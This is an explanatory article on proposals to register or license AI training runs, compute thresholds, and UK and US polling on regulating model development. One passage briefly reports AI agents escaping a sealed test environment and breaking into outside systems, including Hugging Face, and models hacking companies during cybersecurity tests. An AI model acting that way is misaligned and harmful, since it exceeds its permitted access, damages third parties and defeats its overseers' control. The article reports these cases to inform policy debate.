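# Public Opinion on Registering AI Training Runs and Regulating How Models Are Made

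## Training runs, release, and the rules proposed for each

Governments can regulate an artificial intelligence (AI) model when a company is about to offer it to users, or earlier, while the company is still building it. A development-stage rule, the earlier kind, might require companies to register large training runs, get a licence before starting one, or stop building certain systems. Pollsters have asked the public in Britain and the United States about such rules since 2023. A British poll in October of that year asked about both the registration of training runs and the creation of new models. Pollsters take the terms in these questions from engineers and draft laws. The meaning of a "yes" answer depends on what happens during a training run and what a government could do about it.

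### From training to use

A company that wants a new model first decides how large it will be, gathers the text and other data it will learn from, and books the chips. Then comes the training run, the computation that sets the model's parameters: the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In the first phase, pretraining, a program shows the model a stretch of text, compares its guess about what comes next with the real continuation, and nudges the parameters towards the right answer. It repeats this over trillions of words, on thousands of chips, for weeks or months. The raw model that comes out is good at continuing text and not much else. The second phase is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. This phase, writes Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*,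 teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. (Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.)

An authority can intervene before a training run starts. A large run takes planning, so the company knows about it well in advance, and a law can require the company to report the planned run or ask permission for it. Once the run is under way, a law can require progress reports, protection against theft of the model's parameters, or a halt.

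Testing is nominally the next stage, but companies also test partly trained versions and train a model further when they dislike the results. During testing, an authority can demand the companies' test results, run its own tests, or send in outside examiners.

Companies use new models internally, often before releasing them to anyone else. Draft laws call this internal deployment or internal use, and a rule that applies only from release does not cover it. Companies use the models for AI research, among other work. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, AI systems do more and more of the work of building their own successors.

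Release, also called deployment, makes the trained model available to users. A company can offer access through an app or a paid connection to its own computers, or it can publish the parameters for anyone to download. It can later shut off the app or connection, but it can't recall published parameters. After release, an authority can require reports of accidents or order a withdrawal. The US government did something close to ordering a withdrawal in June 2026, when export controls forced Anthropic to remove public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Commerce Department rescinded the controls by the end of the month.

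### How large is a large run?

Most laws on training use compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, to define which runs they cover. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that compute was the most suitable measure then available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk and regulators can quantify it.

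A rule of thumb gives a decent estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a chunk of text, usually a word or part of one. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of learning. To predict one token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, so another 4. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

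6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly four times the 10²⁵ threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and well under half of the 10²⁶ threshold that American rules have mostly used. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to cross the American threshold with a model of the same size.

The company chooses both inputs to the formula before the run begins, so it can calculate the result in advance. This makes it practical to register a *planned* run. The model's capabilities are much harder to predict at that point. The formula covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the operations that reinforcement learning adds.

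Some bills set thresholds in dollars, either alone or alongside other measures. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

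### What each kind of rule demands

Rules that sound alike can differ a great deal in how much power they hand to the state.

| Rule | What the company must do | Who decides whether the work goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tell an authority that a training run is planned or under way | The company |
| Monitoring | Keep supplying information during the run, or let inspectors in | The company, unless the authority also has a power to halt |
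| Licensing | Get permission before building or releasing the model | The authority |
| Pre-release testing | Test the trained model, or hand it over for testing | The company, unless a bad result can block release |
| Ban on building | Refrain from building the system at all | The legislature, in advance |

The categories are less distinct than the table suggests. A testing rule that includes the power to block release works much like a release licence. A register can list companies or training runs, and a register of companies does not necessarily give notice that a particular run is about to start.

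Most current proposals would license the release of a model, but Representative Pramila Jayapal's October 2026 framework would license the firm. Congress would have to authorize any AI firm valued at $1 billion or more, and smaller firms would apply to a new federal body for a charter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). High-risk systems would also need approval before release.

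### Where the law stands in December 2026

The closest the United States has come to a register of training runs was a reporting requirement in President Biden's October 2023 executive order. Companies had to tell the federal government when they were training or planning to train the most powerful models, generally those using more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to share safety-test results and the steps they took to protect the models' parameters, but they did not need permission to train. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

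The European duty has applied since August 2025. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10²⁵ FLOP or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends. Here too, the company can carry on without waiting for approval. The law then presumes that the model carries "systemic risk", which means the company must also evaluate the model and reduce its dangers.

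California has the best-known American statute, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, or SB 53. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Larger developers must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. SB 53 does not create a register of training runs or require a licence. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes much stronger recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom made in late 2026 but that are not yet law, including emergency shutdown orders and a cap on the compute a company may use for AI research done by AI systems.

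Federal policy since 2025 has been formally voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", as Lau and colleagues report. This request applies at the release stage. In September the heads of the main AI companies signed an accord with the president that also consists largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Both the order and the accord may be less voluntary in practice. The White House has set a deadline of December 31 for hiring the outside auditors, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, think that a bill requiring official approval before release would in effect formalize what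 the administration already does.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, is one of three proposals before Congress. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and would give the government the power to block dangerous models. They differ in how early in a model's life they would apply. MONITOR would require developers to get a licence before releasing a model.

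The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal as well as external use. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow or the inputs to development. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most other provisions would wait 18 months. The draft's sponsors do not always present it as a rule about building models. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), its Republican backer, Celeste Maloy, focuses on release, saying that companies should show they have "done their homework before those systems go into wide use".

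Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three and, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards. The earlier version, from July 2026, combined several kinds of rule. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would have applied once a company began training a model above 10²⁶ operations. Large developers would have registered with a new official, who would have kept a public list of the companies. After a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could have suspended a model's development as well as its use, provisionally for 45 days and then for 90 days at a time.

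Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 that they would seek a permanent ban on developing and deploying "artificial superintelligence". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes the definition in their summary, which includes systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Read literally, this sets a low bar for superintelligence because it includes systems that only match human performance.

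Any of these proposals would have to get through a slow-moving Congress and past a president who, as AP puts it, has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

### Why act before release, and why not

The argument for regulating development is that a model can do harm before any customer uses it. Theft is the simplest case, because a trained model is a set of files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the safeguards its maker would have added at release. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) accordingly defined catastrophic risk to include a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. State law is narrower. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the California and New York statutes generally tie a reportable safety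 incident to actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. A theft that has not yet caused such harm may therefore go unreported.

Internal use is the second worry, and it is growing because companies now keep their strongest models in-house for a period. In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the signatories, published the letter (ARI 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made similar proposals in November 2026. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarizes them. They include mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build the next one.

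The third worry, harm during development, was hypothetical until July 2026. That month, an OpenAI agent escaped its sealed environment during an internal test and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. The agent ran on two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased prototype, and OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, because the test environment had stayed connected to the internet.

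These cases are good evidence that rules starting at release come too late for some dangers. A law can easily miss those dangers. The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced two days after OpenAI admitted the breach that prompted it, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill would not cover that breach, because it applies to systems that operators offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing. The cases are weaker evidence for registration in particular. The government would have learned from a register that OpenAI was training something large, but disconnecting the test from the internet would have required inspection or a security standard backed by penalties.

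Opponents object first to the burden. In 2024, after California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, the Stanford professor and former Google executive Andrew Ng told Myrow, in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*, that it would "drive a lot of lawyers' fees" without making AI any safer. More fundamentally, Ng objected to regulating a general-purpose technology at all. The same model can draft a lease or help with a fraud, and its maker cannot foresee every use, so a duty to prevent harm leaves the maker guessing what the law requires. On this view, the law should bind people who use AI dangerously. A draft in Congress, described by Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, made a similar distinction. It would have set aside state laws on how companies build models for three years, but left alone state laws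 on how people use them.

Ng's objection is strong against liability and against licences with vague conditions. It is much weaker against registration, which requires a company to report a fact it already knows. The drawback of registration is that companies would lose some secrecy. They mostly keep their training compute private for competitive reasons, and a register would make them disclose it, at least to the authority. The objection about uses doesn't obviously address theft, where the user is the thief, or internal use, where the only user is the company that made the model.

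Another argument against pauses and bans concerns foreign rivals. Amodei wants binding rules and a slower pace, but he calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. This argument does not apply to a duty to notify, because developers who give notice can still proceed.

### Compute as a stand-in for capability

All the compute thresholds assume that more training compute makes a model more capable, and so more dangerous. This is generally true, but legal thresholds based on it have begun to fail. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records. Better algorithms had produced gains that would once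 have required more chips. A registration rule at 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the 2023 order, would have missed most of the models that one of the leading AI companies released that year.

Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than the company's o3 but scored 137 on the same index, against o3's 149. These comparisons are rough because the companies measure pretraining on different data. They suggest, though, that a limit on pretraining alone would leave a lot of room for capabilities to improve. Kaplan warns that such a limit could also push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

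One remedy is to lower the compute threshold. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that the company had been recommending 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers since June. He added that reliance on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026). If that is right, the usual American threshold would not have covered the case that campaigners cite most often for acting early. Anthropic expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models than of most competitors', which makes its recommendation more credible.

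A lower compute threshold also covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028. A registry could handle that many entries, but an office that had to license or test each model would need a large staff.

Anthropic also suggests relying less on any single number and combining tests of what a finished model can do, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to building new systems. These relate much more directly to what people fear from AI. But nobody can test a finished model before the run that produces it, so an authority that wants notice of a planned run still has little to go on except how much compute the company intends to use.

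## The British polls that asked about registration and model creation

On 18 and 19 October 2023, YouGov ran an online poll asking UK adults about requiring the registration of large training runs and regulating how companies create models. The poll was for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. According to ControlAI's *Poll Results*, YouGov surveyed 2,086 adults and weighted the sample to match the UK adult population. Two weeks after the poll, the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

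ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports large majorities for both ideas. On whether companies should have to register large training runs, 74% agreed, 8% disagreed and 18% did not know. On whether policy should regulate the creation of AI models, as opposed to their deployment, 71% agreed, 9% disagreed and 20% did not know. ControlAI emphasised that most people backed these proposals "in spite of the technical nature of these questions" when they could have picked "don't know". But their agreement is strong evidence of support only if they had some idea what a training run was.

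### What did people agree to?

ControlAI's summary refers readers to the full results, but YouGov's tables do not appear in searches. The tables would give the exact questions, their order and the answers by party, age and sex. Without them, ControlAI's paraphrases are the only guide to the wording.

The paraphrase of the registration question omits most of what would matter in a law, including which authority would keep the register and how large a "large" run is. It is also unclear whether YouGov explained the term "training run" before asking about it, or whether the question used the word "large" at all. A month later YouGov asked a similar question in four EU countries, where support ranged from 63% in France to 68% in Germany. ControlAI's *Polling Shows Europeans Want Legal Requirements for AI Development* (2023) describes that question as being about training runs "for powerful models".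 "Powerful" hints at danger in a way that "large" does not, so if the British questionnaire also used "powerful", some of the 74% may have been reacting to that word.

The question about model creation has a different problem, which is that "as opposed to deployment" is ambiguous. The phrase could explain what creation means, in which case a yes supports rules on building models, whatever happens at release. Or it could pose a choice, in which case a yes means that the government should regulate creation *instead of* deployment. The first reading is much more likely, because 70% in the same poll also wanted the government to have the power to prohibit the release of AI models. Since 71% favoured regulating creation, at least 41% must have favoured both, and few of them can have meant that release should be left alone.

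Without the tables, we also can't tell how strongly people felt. Pollsters often offer a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" and add the top two answers together. A published total of 74% could therefore consist mostly of people who strongly agreed or mostly of people who only tended to agree, which would be much softer support. Question order matters too, because people who have just answered several questions about superhuman AI and fake pornography are likely to view a register more favorably than people who are asked about the register first.

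ControlAI's summary also contains small errors. It dates the EU referendum to 2017 instead of 2016. It gives 12% as the share of people with "much or little trust" in technology chief executives, which can't be right, since around 80% of each main party's voters had little or no trust in them. The 12% are presumably the people with a lot of trust or some. The summary also describes the 60% figure in three ways: as support for an international treaty banning "smarter-than-human" AI, as the belief that policy should prevent superintelligent AI from emerging, and as the belief that policy should prevent AI from acquiring superhuman capabilities outright. These might refer to one, two or three questions. None of these problems casts doubt on the 74% or the 71%, but they are another reason to want the originals and not to rely heavily on the exact words of a paraphrase.

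### The rest of the October poll

The other questions ranged from fake images to international treaties. ControlAI published the level of opposition for only some of them.

| Proposal or statement, as ControlAI paraphrases it | Support | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ban non-consensual deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people) | 86% | 5% |
| Hold technology companies liable for harms their technology causes | 79% | not published |
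| Set up a global watchdog to regulate AI | 78% | 8% |
| Require companies to register large training runs | 74% | 8% |
| Make it a goal of policy to prevent AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities | 74% | not published |
| Treat AI as a dangerous and powerful technology | 72% | not published |
| Regulate the creation of AI models, as opposed to deployment | 71% | 9% |
| Give government the power to prohibit the release of models | 70% | not published |
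| Let government regulate current state-of-the-art AI | 69% | not published |
| Limit AI models that nobody currently understands | 69% | 11% |
| Ban smarter-than-human AI by international treaty | 60% | not published |
| Slow down the increase in AI capabilities | 57% | 24% |

Four of these proposals deal most directly with the stages of making and releasing a model: registration, creation, release and the regulation of today's leading models. Support for them ranges from 69% to 74%. Registration is one of the mildest rules, since the company still decides whether to go ahead. Support was only four points lower for one of the strongest, which would let the government prohibit a model's release.

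The four figures fit two explanations equally well. Most people who want rules on AI may want them at every stage, or many people may have treated each question as asking something like "should the government keep AI under control?" and given the same answer each time. If the second explanation is right, the poll is good evidence that people want AI controlled in general, but poor evidence of their views on registration.

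On the question about slowing down, 57% were in support, 24% were opposed and 19% were neither. Support was 17 points lower than for registration and opposition was 16 points higher, while the remainder hardly changed. A good number of respondents who would accept a register therefore objected to holding the technology back. This makes the support for registration a little more believable, because it shows that respondents distinguished between at least some proposals rather than agreeing with everything YouGov put to them. It also suggests that registration is popular partly because it has no obvious downside for the public. A rule that visibly delayed new products would probably meet opposition closer to the 24% who opposed slowing down than to the 8% who opposed registration.

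Stricter proposals did not always get less support. A treaty banning smarter-than-human AI is more drastic than slowing the growth of AI capabilities, but 60% supported the treaty and 57% the slowdown. Even more people, 74%, endorsed the goal of preventing AI from *rapidly* acquiring superhuman abilities, although in practice a government would pursue that goal largely through such a slowdown. The most likely explanation is that people were judging the technology in the question more than the rule. Superhuman AI sounds alarming and did not yet exist in 2023, while "AI capabilities" include those of the chatbots people already had on their phones.

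### The follow-up in January 2025

YouGov polled for ControlAI again on 16 and 17 January 2025, surveying 2,344 adults. Since the earlier poll, Labour had won the 2024 election after promising new AI rules, and had then repeatedly delayed its bill (Perrigo, 2025, *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*). That January, Prime Minister Keir Starmer talked about using AI for growth. Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body, tested companies' models before release but had no authority to make the companies change anything.

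The new questions followed this situation, and they followed ControlAI's own programme. Several of the proposals are ones that the group describes as its own. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) gives these levels of support:

| Proposal, as ControlAI paraphrases it | Support | Stage at which it would apply |
|---|---|---|
| A safety regime for AI development | 87% | Disputed (see below) |
| Mandatory testing of advanced models by AISI | 82% | Probably before release |
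| Legal accountability for companies when AI causes harm | 82% | After the harm |
| Monitoring of large compute clusters | 76% | Development and use |
| A ban on AI that could break out of its environment | 75% | Development |
| Making AISI a regulator | 74% | Depends on its powers |
| Halting the quick development of superintelligence | 73% | Development |
| A licensing regime | 71% | Not specified |
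| A ban on AI that could recursively improve itself | 63% | Development |
| A ban on AI that could become smarter than humans | 60% | Development |

The highest figure, 87%, is the hardest to interpret because two sources describe the poll item differently. ControlAI calls it a safety regime for AI development, which would make it by far the most popular development-stage rule in either poll. Perrigo describes a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, which is a release-stage rule like those people expect for medicines and cars. Both descriptions are paraphrases, and only YouGov's wording could show which is closer. Without that wording, the 87% can't be taken as support for regulating how companies build models.

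The licensing result is similarly ambiguous. The 71% who supported "a licensing regime" may have had in mind a licence for a training run, a release or the company itself, or they may just have felt that dangerous things need a licence.

Monitoring compute clusters comes closest to registration. A compute cluster is a large group of linked chips, usually in one data centre. An authority monitoring clusters could notice a big training run even if the developer did not disclose it. But the same chips also run finished models for customers, and cloud companies often own the clusters and rent them out. Monitoring would therefore affect businesses that never train a model and continue for as long as the cluster operated, whereas registration requires a notice from the developer. Support for monitoring was still high, at 76%.

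Support for the three bans varied considerably, even though each would stop companies from building something. Three quarters of the sample wanted to prohibit AI that could escape its environment, and 60% wanted to prohibit AI that could become smarter than people. It makes sense that more people hesitated over the second ban, because greater intelligence might cure diseases, while escape benefits no one. Most respondents would also have considered these capabilities hypothetical in January 2025. Read literally, a ban on AI that could break out would have covered the OpenAI models that did so in July 2026, and a strict ban on self-improvement might affect any company that uses AI to build its next model. The people who said yes probably did not have such broad bans in mind.

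ControlAI published no figures for opposition or don't-know answers in this second poll, so readers can't make the comparison that was most useful in the first. With 60% in favour of a ban on smarter-than-human AI, the other 40% could be mostly opponents or mostly people with no view, and a legislator would want to know which. ControlAI also states that respondents "consistently and decisively" preferred a government-supervised framework "designed to prevent potential dangers" to the current unregulated approach, but it gives no percentages. If the question described the framework that way, the result is close to worthless, because hardly anyone opposes preventing dangers.

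### Why the two polls are not a trend

The 2023 and 2025 polls asked about different policies, so the differences between their results may not reflect a change in public opinion. Support for registering training runs was 74% in 2023, and support for monitoring compute clusters was 76% in 2025. Slowing the growth of capabilities had 57% support in 2023, while halting the quick development of superintelligence had 73% in 2025.

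Neither comparison can show whether opinion changed, because the questions changed. In the second pair, one question is about AI capabilities in general and the other is about superintelligence. A similar difference in subject produced a 17-point gap within the October 2023 poll, when the same people answered questions about slowing capabilities and about superhuman AI on the same day. The change in the question could therefore explain the 16-point difference between the two years by itself.

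As for registration and monitoring, two points would be too little even if the questions had been identical. For two random samples, chance alone will produce differences of up to about this size 19 times out of 20:

1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 2,086 + 0.76 × 0.24 ÷ 2,344) ≈ 0.026

Each term under the square root is the share of a sample who agreed, times the share who did not, divided by the number of people in that sample. The result is 2.6 percentage points, which is larger than the two-point difference. YouGov draws its samples from a panel of volunteers and then weights them, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

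The question on smarter-than-human AI came closest to being repeated, and it found 60% support both times. But the 2023 proposal was an international treaty, while ControlAI's 2025 list included a prohibition without mentioning a treaty. Someone might well support a ban that binds every country but oppose one that binds only Britain. The matching figures could mean that opinion was stable, or that it shifted and the change in wording offset the shift. Trust in technology chief executives fell slightly, from 12% to 9%, according to Perrigo's report of the second poll, but the report again omits the wording needed to tell whether the question stayed the same.

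To measure a trend, YouGov would have had to repeat the October 2023 questions with the same wording and answer options, preferably in the same place in the questionnaire. In the two separate polls, taken 15 months apart and under different governments, large majorities backed most of the rules that ControlAI proposed.

### Is there a cross-party mandate?

ControlAI argues that these results give politicians a mandate to regulate AI. In 2023 it described a "demographically and politically diverse mandate" for regulation at home and internationally, and said neither major party risked alienating many voters by acting. In 2025 it claimed a "public mandate" for narrow rules on the most capable systems. Its executive director, Andrea Miotti, told Perrigo that "the British public is very clear about what they want". Alongside the second poll, 16 lawmakers from both major parties signed a statement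 calling for such rules.

The party figures that ControlAI published do support part of this, and they show an unusual degree of agreement for British politics in 2023. More than 70% of Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat voters alike thought policy should prevent AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities, as did more than 70% of both Leave and Remain voters. Among Remain voters, 85% supported a global watchdog, as did 81% of Leave voters. Distrust of technology chief executives was similar across parties, at 78% of Conservative, 81% of Labour and 83% of Liberal Democrat voters.

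Labour voters were more likely than Conservatives to call AI an important issue for public policy (73% to 63%). Leave voters were more likely than Remain voters to support the treaty to ban superintelligent AI (69% to 60%), though their views on the EU might suggest the opposite.

None of these figures concern registration or model creation. ControlAI gave no party breakdown for either question, and it described support as "non-partisan" and spread across ages and both sexes in a passage about deepfakes. The overall totals still allow a rough check. Only 8% of the whole sample opposed registration, so a majority of a party's voters could have opposed it only if those voters made up less than about 16% of the sample. At the 2019 election the Conservatives won about 14 million votes and Labour about 10 million, or very roughly 26% and 19% of the adult population, both above that threshold.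 If every opponent of registration had been a Conservative voter, about 31% of Conservative voters (8 ÷ 0.26) would have opposed it.

So neither large party's voters can have been mostly against registration. This doesn't prove that most of them supported it, since the don't-knows might have been concentrated in one party. That seems unlikely given the answers to the other questions, and YouGov's tables probably show majority support among both Conservative and Labour voters. Voters for a smaller party could have been solidly opposed, because a group that makes up 7% of a sample has little effect on the total.

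ControlAI writes of voters and "the British electorate", which is a little misleading because YouGov's sample represented all adults, including those who do not vote. Non-voters seem to have been less supportive. Overall support for a global watchdog was 78%, lower than among either Leave or Remain voters, so support among people who had voted for neither side must have been below 78%. By the same reasoning, their support for the treaty was below 60%.

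A mandate also implies that people want a particular government to act, but YouGov's own polling found little confidence in UK governments to regulate AI. On 26 October 2023, a week after the first ControlAI poll, YouGov (2023) asked 2,805 adults in Great Britain how confident they were that current and future UK governments could effectively regulate the development and use of AI. Only 13% expressed confidence, 73% had little or none, and 14% did not know. Confidence was low across parties too. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* puts it at 17% among Conservative voters and 13% among Labour voters. Even among people most optimistic about AI's impact, 58% doubted that governments could regulate it.

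People can want a rule and still expect the government to administer it badly, so this doubt doesn't contradict the 74% finding. It is relevant to which rules would satisfy the public, though. Officials need fairly little expertise to keep a register, but a licensing office has to judge whether a model is safe enough to build, and most respondents doubted the government had that kind of competence.

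## Support for rules at each stage, from training to release

In ControlAI's October 2023 poll, British support was almost the same for registering large training runs (74%) as for letting the government prohibit a release (70%). In later polls by other pollsters in Britain and the United States, support ranges from 17% for an immediate ban on AI research to 89% for independent review before release. Most of that range comes from how much each rule would stop, more than from how early it applies. Pollsters tend to ask about pauses and bans for early development and about reviews and disclosure for later stages, so dislike of a ban can easily be mistaken for dislike of early regulation.

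### Before a training run starts

Rules at the earliest stage would restrict AI research itself, or the chips and buildings that a training run needs. Public First, a British research firm, polled UK adults about both in 2024 (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, *What does the public think about AI?*, 2024). Respondents could say that each policy should happen now, that it might become necessary later, or that it was a bad idea. A ban on new AI research was the only policy that more people called a bad idea (40%) than wanted immediately (17%), though around half were open to a ban at some point.

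The ban is a poor test of how people feel about early rules in general because, taken literally, it would stop a university project on cancer scans as well as the next big chatbot. A milder policy, which would also apply before training, would keep track of the data centres and advanced chips that companies could use to build advanced AI. It had 63% support, 46 points more than the ban.

Later rules on the list were only slightly more popular than tracking chips. Requiring companies to disclose details such as their training data and safety testing had 68% support. Making them legally liable for harm, a rule that applies only after something has gone wrong, had 70%, seven points more than the mildest early rule.

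In June and July 2026, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up from 49% in February and March, and 14% were in favour, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Although a shortage of data centres would limit training more surely than any register could, this opposition does not show support for rules on training. The question was about the respondent's own area, and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) attributes the backlash to a surge in electricity prices.

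### During training

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American think tank that favours AI regulation, polled 1,132 registered voters online after President Biden issued his executive order on AI in October 2023. The margin of error was 3.8 points. *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations Support President Biden's Executive Order* reports that 71% thought testing and monitoring of large, powerful training runs "are important and should be made stronger", while 10% thought such requirements put undue restrictions on AI companies.

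That is a lead of 61 points, but respondents who thought the order was about right had no obvious answer to choose. Some of the remaining 19% may have held that view, and others presumably had no opinion. The word "stronger" is also a problem. The order already went further than registration, so anyone who wanted it strengthened wanted more than a register, but probably few respondents knew this. The 71% is decent evidence that voters did not want the government to go easy on training, but much weaker evidence that they wanted any particular addition to the order.

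The order's requirement to report training runs was the provision closest to registration. The AI Policy Institute lists it among the most popular provisions but gives no percentage. The summary describes it as a provision to "prevent companies from training powerful AI models without Americans' knowledge". This overstates what the order did, since companies had to inform the federal government and not the public. If the questionnaire used the same words, some respondents were supporting public disclosure, which is a more demanding rule than a confidential register.

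AIPI's other results were close to its result on training. Among respondents, 69% supported the order as a whole and 15% opposed it. When AIPI asked what mattered most, 71% chose restricting potentially dangerous capabilities, and 15% chose wider access and lower prices for consumers. Three quarters wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. As in the first ControlAI poll, answers this similar could reflect a general wish to see AI under control. But support did vary, falling to 61% for a rule about screening orders for synthetic biological material, which is at least as technical as a rule about training runs.

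### The pace of building

In September 2026, three American pollsters asked about the speed of AI development. Slower development is a goal rather than a rule, but a government that wanted it would have to act while companies are developing their models, because by release the models are already built.

Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September and asked which of four views they held on what AI companies in the United States should do. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 30% thought companies should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that another 47% wanted companies to slow down for the same purpose, 14% wanted them to keep the current pace and 5% wanted them to go faster.

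Although 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, only 30% chose a stop, even a temporary one. In the same poll, 86% supported making companies that develop AI systems meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The gap between 86% and 30% exaggerates how much more people favored standards than a stop, because they could support standards without giving up another option, while the question on pace made them choose one option out of four. Many of those who chose to slow down might have accepted a pause if the only alternative had been the current pace.

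Other polls also suggest that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults a week earlier, from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people preferred slowing down and very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the country had to compete. In a June poll reported in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%.

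The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% said too fast and 8% too slowly. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that 27% said about right. NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, using a panel it had recruited at random, and the margin of error was 2.9 points.

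AP and NORC interviewed US adults at almost exactly the same time as Quinnipiac did. In the Quinnipiac poll, 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, while 64% in the AP and NORC poll thought development was too fast. Sampling error can account for about 4.5 points of a difference between polls of this size, which leaves most of the 13-point gap to the questions and the methods. Quinnipiac gave people a reason to slow down, which was to evaluate safety, whereas AP and NORC asked only about the speed, and someone could reasonably think the pace is about right and still want companies to stop and check.

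British opinion about the speed of AI development is similar. In *What the UK public thinks about AI*, a report from Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, 65% thought AI was developing too fast and 2% too slowly. YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults in December 2025 for the study, called the UK AI Compass, with extra interviews among ethnic minorities and voters in marginal seats. The effective sample size after weighting was 2,774. The survey also found that 85% thought the country needed stronger laws to make AI safe and secure, while 10% preferred to rely on voluntary industry guidelines.

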